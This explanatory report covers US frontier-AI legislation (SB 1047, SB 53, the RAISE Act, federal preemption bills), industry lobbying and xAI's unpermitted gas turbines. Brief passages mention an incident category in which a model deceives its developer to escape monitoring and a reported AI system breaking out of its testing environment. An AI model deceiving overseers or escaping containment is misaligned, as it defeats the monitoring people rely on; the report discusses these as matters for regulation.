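OpenAI predicted that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". It also quoted Representative Lofgren's warning that companies might "simply not release models in California". ThePrint reported that Meta told Wiener the bill threatened to make the state unfavourable to AI development.

Andreessen Horowitz supported this prediction with precedents. Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had moved their headquarters to Texas, but neither move had much to do with AI regulation. Apple and Meta provided a better precedent when they announced that they would keep some AI models out of their products in the European Union. Their decisions show that large companies will withhold a product from a very big market, but are weaker evidence that they will move their engineers.

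### Start-ups and open models

Opponents presented the bill as a threat to small companies. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, organised a letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called that "categorically false". The claim came from a clause in an early draft that would have made company officers certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires a wilful falsehood, so an officer who honestly failed to foresee misuse would not have committed it. The final bill required only a signed statement.

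Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the training costs of early-stage AI start-ups "routinely exceed" $100 million, and that several companies it funded had raised more than that for training. A company can spread that money over several models, but SB 1047 would probably have covered a few very rich start-ups. The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but the final text set a high threshold for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 operations. The firm pointed out that at least three existing models exceeded that figure. Two of them were made by Google and Meta, which had used that much computing to train a model from scratch. A start-up would have had to use a comparable amount to adapt an existing model before it reached the threshold.

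The objection about open models was better founded. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't take them back, and SB 1047 would have made it partly responsible for what others did with them. The computer scientists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun opposed the bill. According to Fortune (2024), opponents said the bill left developers afraid of liability for models their customers had modified. Lofgren and Eshoo expected developers to keep their best models closed, which would hurt the small firms and researchers who build on open ones. They added that someone in another state could still publish a dangerous model, and Californians could download it.

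The final bill eased the problem a little by requiring developers only to take reasonable care and to be able to shut down the copies they controlled. Some chilling effect on open model releases still seems likely. This is the most plausible way SB 1047 could have helped China, since users who could no longer get good American open models might have turned to Chinese ones.

### Two developers on the same day

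Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 21, the same day that OpenAI wrote to Wiener. Anthropic had obtained many of the amendments it wanted and now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It called the burden feasible for "companies like ours". It still worried that the state might intervene too heavily before any harm had occurred, and that the deadline for reporting incidents was too short.

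Anthropic did not mention China. Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, were competing to build the most capable models, and SB 1047 would have bound them equally. If competition were what stopped companies from accepting safety rules, a rule that bound both should have appealed to OpenAI as well. OpenAI had other reasons to object, including its view that the federal government was better able to judge biological and nuclear risks. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator presented themselves as defenders of small companies, but Transformer points out that both owned stakes in OpenAI.

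### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) did not mention China in his veto message of September 29 either. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used, so even a large system performing a trivial task would face strict standards. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do.

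Newsom rejected some of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and said that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. But he worried about curtailing innovation, and noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Wiener's office replied that Newsom had criticised the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much.

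Newsom's concern about small models points towards a broader law, the opposite of what the start-ups' defenders wanted. It is also hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53, which applies at the same 10^26 operations and whose rules depend no more than SB 1047's on where people use a model. He probably objected more to SB 1047's duties and penalties than to its threshold. Lobbying may also have played a part. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's hostile account of the campaign, reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

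### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 put much of it into law. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments. The law forbids developers to mislead the public about what they do, but it does not set a safety standard they must meet.

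The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and listed the cuts legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The journalist Jason Winshell argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late changes left those protections much weaker than they look.

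SB 53 also changed the definition of an incident, so that a developer has to report unauthorised access to a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. If foreign spies copied the weights of America's best model and nobody was hurt, the developer would generally not have to tell the state. When legislators narrowed the law after industry objections, they dropped a reporting duty that would have helped the United States in the AI race.

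New York began with a tougher bill. It applied to models that had cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, said the bill would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership", TechCrunch reported in *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. The group had set out to defeat Bores, the bill's sponsor, in his run for Congress.

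Governor Kathy Hochul gave a different reason for wanting changes, writing that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

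| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, amended 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Same thresholds as SB 53 |
| Testing | Required before release, with yearly outside audits and a ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | Developer describes its own approach and must follow it | Much as in SB 53 |
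| Disclosure | Safety protocol and audit report, with sensitive parts removed | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much as in SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
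| Positions in the industry | Anthropic cautiously in favour; OpenAI, IBM, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator against; Google against unless amended; Meta had concerns | Anthropic in favour; Chamber of Progress and Silicon Valley Leadership Group against; TechNet against unless amended | Leading the Future against the original bill |

### What has happened since

SB 53 is unlikely to have delayed any release by much, because a developer may publish its report at the same time as the model and may include it in the technical document that usually accompanies a launch. Brookings notes that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claimed to do. The main change is that companies can now be penalized for breaking those promises. That constraint is loose, because a company writes its own framework and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

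As of late 2026, the public record of compliance with SB 53 is too thin to show whether the law has been harmless or ruinous. California's first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027, and companies submit their assessments of the risks from models they use internally to the state in confidence. SB 53 does not require companies to disclose how much compliance cost them or whether they held back a model because of the law.

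A lack of recorded violations would not prove much about compliance either. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies obey the law and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's own assessment that the law "does a little, not enough".

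Indirect evidence suggests that the industry can tolerate laws of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues observe in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that AI made striking advances in the year after SB 53 passed. They want California to build on the law with better model evaluations and fuller information about serious incidents. Some of them have since joined Anthropic or the state office that receives the incident reports, so they are not entirely independent. But *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, also calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point". Illinois has passed a similar law.

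In June 2026 a leading developer, apparently OpenAI, proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law, which would then override the states' own laws. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the plan. A company would be unlikely to propose rules as a national standard if it thought they would give China the lead, though this one may mainly have wanted to avoid stricter state laws.

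None of this shows that the predictions about SB 1047 were wrong. SB 53 requires no audits and does not ban the release of dangerous models, and it does not make developers liable for what others do with their models, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out. The effect of such liability on open models is therefore still unknown. Start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue have only light duties, so their survival is weak evidence of how they would have coped with SB 1047. Companies' decisions to stay in California are also weak evidence, since SB 53 gave them little reason to leave.

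China did catch up quickly after the veto. DeepSeek released R1 less than four months later, even though SB 1047 was not in force to slow American developers. This shows that a lead can shrink without a safety rule, but it doesn't show how much faster the lead might have shrunk if the bill had become law.

New York may provide a better test. Its law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the duties there could become heavier. California legislators opened their new session in December 2026 with bills on independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Legislators had removed outside checks and other provisions from SB 53 to satisfy its opponents.

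## The campaign to override state AI laws

California and New York passed their safety laws while the AI industry and its allies in Washington were trying to stop states from making any. Congress can override state law on matters of interstate commerce, and in March 2025 OpenAI and Google both asked for federal protection from state rules on frontier models. Supporters of a federal override say that differing state laws slow American developers and so help China. They have used this argument both for proposals to replace state laws with one national standard and for proposals to remove them without replacing them.

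### Ten years without state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the ban covered laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to build or use. The clause set no federal standard, so unless Congress passed another law, nobody would have had to test a model or report an accident under state or federal law for a decade.

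The Senate's Byrd rule was an obstacle to this, because it keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of budget bills. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee got around the rule by rewriting the clause so that states had to observe the moratorium if they wanted money from a federal broadband programme. A state could then keep its AI laws, but some of its residents would have slower internet connections.

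Negotiators later cut the moratorium from ten years to five, but the compromise collapsed, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That count exaggerates the opposition, since Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had lost. By September he was saying that it would come back.

State legislators took the vote as permission to keep legislating. That same month, Scott Wiener added transparency requirements for frontier developers to SB 53 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Sarah Lightner, a Michigan Republican, had recently introduced her own frontier safety bill.

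Supporters of preemption failed again in late 2025, when they tried to add it to the annual defence bill. Congress almost always passes that bill, so it attracts provisions that could not pass alone.

### Executive Order 14365

Congress had twice refused to override state AI laws, so on December 11, 2025 the president tried to do it through lawsuits and funding conditions. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) begins by claiming that leadership in AI will bring the United States "dominance across many domains". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one directed federal agencies to pressure the states.

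The administration put pressure on states through litigation and federal funding. The attorney general set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Her memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats the president's complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The Commerce Department had until March 11 to send the task force a list of "onerous" state laws. The order directed agencies to make certain federal funds conditional on a state's compliance. It also called for Congress to create a national framework that would leave in place state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI.

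The order named only one state law, Colorado's SB24-205, which covers discrimination rather than frontier safety, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) points out. The law requires companies to disclose and prevent discrimination by algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage, a college place or a job. xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the challenge in April 2026, objecting that the law makes an exception for algorithms that discriminate in order to increase diversity. Brett Shumate, an assistant attorney general, added that success in the AI race depended on "removing barriers to innovation and adoption across sectors".

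The objection about diversity has nothing to do with China, whatever its merits. Shumate's remark about adoption is at least relevant to the diffusion race, since a bank that fears a discrimination suit may put off using AI. But a rule about mortgage algorithms does not affect how soon an American company trains its next frontier model.

The pressure worked in Colorado without a court ruling. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decided the company's request to block it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. A compromise bill in the legislature then dropped the compulsory bias audits and disclosures and postponed the law to January 2027, as AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) reports. The pressure did not stop New York, where Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month that Trump signed the order,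 or Illinois, which passed its own frontier law the following year.

Andreessen Horowitz has offered courts a broader theory in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), which argues that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. The theory relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how far a state may burden interstate trade even where Congress has passed no law. The paper argues that bills in California and New York impose costs on the rest of the country that far outweigh the local benefits, and that inaction by Congress does not entitle states to fill the gap.

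That is a respectable constitutional argument about who should regulate. But if a court accepted it before Congress acted, no American law would require frontier developers to take precautions against catastrophe.

### What the federal bills of 2026 offered in exchange

The White House published a framework for Congress in March 2026. Biometric Update reports that it called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and would have let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. Under the framework, states were not to regulate AI development, on the grounds that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a report from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, notes that the administration also defended the framework as protection against "woke" laws in Democratic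 states. The administration counted the RAISE Act among these laws, although the act deals with catastrophic risk.

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the administration began to take the security risks more seriously. By June Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had released a draft federal bill with real duties in it, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

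The draft copied most of what California, New York and Illinois required, and in some respects went further. Large developers would have had to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year and again every six months. The definition of a reportable incident did not require that anyone had been hurt, so it would probably have closed the gap that SB 53 leaves for stolen model weights. But the draft left out a type of incident that the states cover, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. It also capped fines at $1 million a day.

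In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so much state law.

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act in July. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte's office promised a single national standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, explained that it would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. States would generally have kept their authority over how people use AI.

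The sponsors still talked about competition, but some now used it to argue for a safety rule. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and said innovation and guardrails were both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries".

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in the autumn, and Politico published it on October 16. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that it applied only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and that in practice only the Commerce Department could have stopped a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law, and that the company's business interests were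 behind it. Anthropic had supported SB 53, so it evidently accepts some binding rules, but its draft was weaker than what two members of Congress had already proposed.

| Proposal | What it would have done to state laws | What would have replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Barred enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | Nothing |
| Senate version, June 2025 | Withheld broadband money from states that enforced them | Nothing |
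| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits and funding conditions | Nothing until Congress acted |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Overrode "undue burdens" and kept states out of AI development | A "minimally burdensome" standard for Congress to write |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Barred laws specifically on model development for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits twice a year |
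| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Overrode new laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models | Similar duties, in tiers by size of developer |

The case for one standard fits the last two proposals but not the moratorium. Developers sell the same model in every state, and a federal agency can draw on classified knowledge about weapons that California does not have. The moratorium would have appealed only to someone who thought there should be no AI safety laws, or who trusted Congress to write a good one later without pressure from the states. Congress's record does not encourage that trust. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026.

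### How much of a patchwork there is

People who complain about the patchwork of state AI laws usually cite the number of bills, as OpenAI did in its March 2025 letter. Thierer, who works at the free-market think tank R Street, told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that there were more than 1,000 bills, including over 130 in New York. He said that letting them become a patchwork would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot" at the start of a race with China.

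Most bills never become law, and these totals cover every subject connected with AI. AEI found in October 2026 that three states had enacted laws on overseeing frontier models: California, New York and Illinois.

The Illinois law closely resembles SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so a developer can write one safety framework and use it in all three states. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison shows where it would have to do something different:

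- **Incident reports.** Illinois has the same 72-hour deadline as New York, which is shorter than California's for most incidents.
- **Audits.** Only Illinois requires an independent audit.
- **Registration.** New York and Illinois want large developers to keep a current filing on their ownership and business.
- **Whistleblowers.** California and Illinois require developers to tell employees about their rights and give them an anonymous way to report problems.

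Penalties also differ, and Illinois and New York set the same higher maximum for repeat violations. But none of these duties conflicts with another. A company can handle most of the differences by reporting every incident within 72 hours, reporting the most urgent ones within California's 24-hour limit, and hiring an auditor for Illinois. The audit would probably add the most expense and staff time. Nothing in the comparison suggests that a developer must wait for a state's approval before releasing a model, so it is hard to see how the three laws could shorten the United States' lead by even a month.

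The president's order says that differing state laws are particularly hard on start-ups. That may be true of AI laws in general, but the state laws on frontier models put their main duties only on the largest developers.

A stronger version of the complaint is that the frontier laws may not agree for long. They agree now partly because New York cut its bill back to match California's. When the Carnegie Endowment compared the bills in July 2025, New York's would still have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Both states may make their laws stricter. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, but other states need not follow it.

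State laws also vary much more when they deal with particular uses of AI, such as chatbots or hiring decisions, so a company that sells such products across the country has a real compliance problem. Yet the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would have left most of these laws in place, while overriding the few state laws that already resembled each other. Separating laws on development from laws on use would also have caused disputes, because a law can regulate both. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law that requires changes to how a developer trains the model.

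The patchwork is therefore a poor reason to override the frontier laws that existed in 2026. It is a better reason for Congress to set a national standard before ten more states pass frontier laws, if that standard is at least as strong as the laws it replaces.

### The money

Leading the Future, the campaign group that attacked New York's RAISE Act as a gift to China, is a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025, after talks between the chief lobbyists of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, and raised more than $140 million. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. In 2026 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million.

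By October 26, 2026, the network had spent $27.4 million on primaries and $7.4 million on the general election. It spent $8.16 million of that, nearly a quarter, opposing Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor. The next largest sum for any candidate was $1.43 million, in support of Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois. Bores's law had already lost its toughest provisions, so the spending against him makes most sense as a warning to other legislators.

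The network also backed some politicians who wanted federal rules. It spent $259,000 supporting Obernolte and endorsed Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat. Both men sponsored the FRONTIER Act. This support is consistent with wanting a national standard, though the bill also offered the industry relief from state laws.

The network's advocacy arm, Build American AI, made China a large part of its message. Wired reported in May 2026 that Build American AI was paying social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. A month later the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, connected Build American AI to a set of fake accounts. One of these, "@JonathanDoomer", posed as a critic of AI and posted pro-China opinions and memes that promoted violence against AI development. Build American AI said the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy.

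The fake pro-Chinese critic of AI is more damaging evidence against the campaign than any of its advertisements. Lobbyists who exaggerate the threat from China may believe in it, but inventing a critic presumably means that the campaign had trouble finding enough real opponents of this kind.

AI companies funded both sides of this fight. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded a network called Public First to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First's advocacy group. Meta set up its own committees to support industry-friendly candidates in state races. The rules Anthropic's donation supports would bind Anthropic too, but a company with a reputation for caution may expect them to burden its competitors more.

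### The midterms and the polls

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, mostly on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. These issues have little to do with catastrophic risk or China.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) argued that AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the groups in favour of safety rules had done well. This does not prove that voters punished candidates for taking the industry's money, since candidates lose for many reasons in a Democratic landslide that large. A long list of winners would not have proved that the money worked either, because many of the candidates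 Leading the Future supported, such as Senator Lindsey Graham and Representative Ritchie Torres, were incumbents, who usually win anyway.

In an AP-NORC poll published that October, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions Transformer's own poll, which found that voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

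Results like these are evidence against the claim that Americans want their government to clear the way for a race. They are weaker evidence about preemption, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could want either strict state laws or a single strict federal one. A question about pace also doesn't measure how people would feel about a slowdown if China kept going, which is what the race argument is about.

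### Three bills that leave state laws alone

Before the election, some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress, to push through a bill of their own. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, thought the FRONTIER Act was one candidate. Another was a bill that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly negotiating, though they seemed far from a deal.

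By December 4 the debate had moved in the other direction. Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI before it, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and his colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Independent organisations would evaluate the models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with her, has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking. He may have held back because the new version drops preemption of state AI laws.

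Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The race argument applies most directly to this sort of rule because the developer has to wait, and how much the American lead shrank would depend on how long the regulator took.

The SAFE AI Act is stronger still. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, published an outline in November and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable when a model's unintended actions harmed third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities,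 and could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. Such limits would slow research itself, so the United States could lose more of its lead each year if China did not match them.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy, a Republican, says it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Preemption has never split neatly along party lines, since many Republicans dislike federal control of their states at least as much as they dislike regulation.

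None of the three is law, and each would need President Trump's signature. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. If the SAFE AI Act became law that month, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model. Most of the other duties would not begin until mid-2028, 18 months later, and until then the states would be developers' main regulators.

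## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

A company that wants to build a large source of air pollution must first get a permit from a regulator, whereas no state law on frontier models makes a developer wait for permission. In 2024 and 2025, xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, ran dozens of gas turbines for a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, before it had a permit. It then set up more in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over the Southaven turbines in April 2026, and the federal government asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because the military uses Grok.

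### Colossus in Memphis

An xAI subsidiary began leasing a former appliance factory in south-west Memphis on March 22, 2024. xAI says it turned the building into a data centre, Colossus, in 122 days, "outpacing every estimate". At first, the local utility could deliver only about 8 megawatts. xAI wanted 150 megawatts, which the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal company that generates the region's electricity, did not approve until November 2024.

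xAI filled the gap with gas turbines. By August 2024 sixteen of them, with a capacity of about 105 megawatts, were powering Colossus, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026). By the end of March 2025 xAI had installed 35, with a capacity of 421 megawatts. It had not applied for an air permit before starting the first sixteen. Local health officials took the view that turbines staying less than a year did not need one. People in Boxtown, the historically Black neighbourhood beside the site, disagreed, and they and their allies wrote hundreds of letters and comments.

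The county health department issued a permit in July 2025, about eleven months after the first turbines were running. It allowed 15 turbines, fewer than half the number xAI had installed, with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts. It also capped their emissions of nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog, at 87 tons a year. At a public meeting, Brent Mayo, an xAI vice president, said the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus. The NAACP took this as a warning that xAI would again use turbines without permits.

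### When a turbine needs a permit

Under the Clean Air Act, each state writes a plan for keeping its air within federal limits. Once the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it. Mississippi's plan requires a permit before anyone builds a new stationary source of common pollutants, unless the source belongs to one of fifteen exempt categories. These include recreational heaters and mobile sources, which are usually cars, trains and other machines that pollute while they move.

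If a bigger plant could emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides in a year, the company must also show by modelling that the plant will not push the surrounding air past federal limits. It must install the best available pollution controls, and the public gets a chance to comment. The threshold is based on what the plant could emit, so low emissions on a particular day don't exempt it. Separate rules for especially toxic pollutants such as formaldehyde apply to plants that could emit 10 tons a year of any one of them.

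xAI's turbines sit on trailers, which makes them easy to move but does not mean that they move while generating electricity. Federal emission standards class a turbine as stationary if it is "not self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function". They add that it may be mounted on a vehicle for portability.

The one-year distinction has some basis in federal law, which treats certain portable engines as "nonroad" if they stay in one place for less than twelve months. But that category excludes engines covered by the federal standards for stationary sources, and those standards cover turbines of this size.

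On July 25, 2025, xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that it considered itself "allowed" to run turbines in Southaven without permits. The department agreed four days later. It considered the turbines exempt because they would stay on trailers and each would be on site for less than twelve months. The NAACP argues that Mississippi's plan contains no exemption for temporary sources and that a state agency cannot create one by letter.

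The EPA seems to have agreed with the NAACP on this point, at least for a while. Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups representing the plaintiffs, says in *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* that the agency confirmed in January 2026 that large gas turbines like xAI's need construction and air permits. Five months later, the Justice Department was in court trying to end the lawsuit.

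### The Southaven power plant

The first three turbines arrived in Southaven on August 1, 2025, a week after xAI wrote to the state. They were meant to power Colossus 2, a second data centre about a mile away in Tennessee. According to Latitude Media, xAI brought them in to supplement its grid connection. xAI's consultants at first told the state to expect 16 turbines, but the plan grew to 18 by mid-September and to 27 in December, which is the number in the NAACP's suit. The total later rose to 57 in June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), and to 69 by October, according to Lin (2026) in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*.

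The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, along with 580 tons of carbon monoxide, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde. These are the plaintiffs' estimates of potential emissions, and nobody has measured actual emissions at the stacks. But the plant would exceed the 250-ton threshold even if the nitrogen oxides estimate were almost seven times too high. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports more recent allegations of over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, presumably because xAI has more than doubled the number of turbines.

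While the temporary turbines were running, xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech applied for a permit to build a permanent plant on the same site with 41 turbines of different makes. Mississippi approved it in March 2026. The permit covers none of the 27 turbines in the suit, but it shows how much difference a permit makes. The last column below divides the annual tonnage by the capacity.

| | Turbines | Capacity | Nitrogen oxides per year | Tons per megawatt |
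|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, under the 2025 permit | 15 | 247 megawatts | 87 tons allowed | 0.35 |
| Southaven, turbines in the lawsuit | 27 | 495 megawatts | about 1,700 tons possible, by the NAACP's estimate | 3.4 |
| Southaven, under the 2026 permit | 41 | 1,200 megawatts | 423 tons allowed | 0.35 |

If the NAACP's estimate is about right, the turbines without permits could emit roughly ten times as much nitrogen oxide per megawatt as those with permits. Most of the difference comes from a catalyst system that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. xAI had fitted this system, or was fitting it, to the 14 smaller turbines. The 13 larger ones, which provide nearly two thirds of the capacity, had only water injection. The NAACP says proper controls could cut nitrogen oxides from those 13 by 90% or more.

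The permit rules would have slowed xAI down even if the state had approved everything immediately, because installing the catalysts takes time. Nine of the 27 turbines were due on site by December 18, 2025, and three weeks later the catalysts on the smaller of those nine were still unfinished.

### Grok and national security

On June 15, 2026, the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then to dismiss it. It argued that only the executive branch can decide whether to enforce federal law, so a private group cannot continue a suit that the government opposes. *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) reports that Harvard Law School's environmental law programme described this as the first such request in a private Clean Air Act case.

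The department also argued on practical grounds that the suit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" by trying to cut off power for AI that supports military operations, the Mississippi Free Press reported. It said Grok had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran. Grok was also one of only four AI models that the government relied on for critical work on top-secret networks, according to The Next Web's *The US government is defending xAI’s polluting turbines*.

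xAI made the same case more bluntly that October in a brief to the federal appeals court, which Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) quotes at length. The company said the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations". If the court shut off the turbines, Grok "would effectively cease to function" and xAI would lose billions of dollars.

The government mostly argued that soldiers need a tool they already use. That claim is easier to check than the race argument that a rule would let a rival get ahead. Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, came closest to the race argument when he told the court that if xAI could not keep improving Grok, the military's ability to "keep pace with adversaries will be impaired". The Justice Department also objected to any delay in developing and training Grok.

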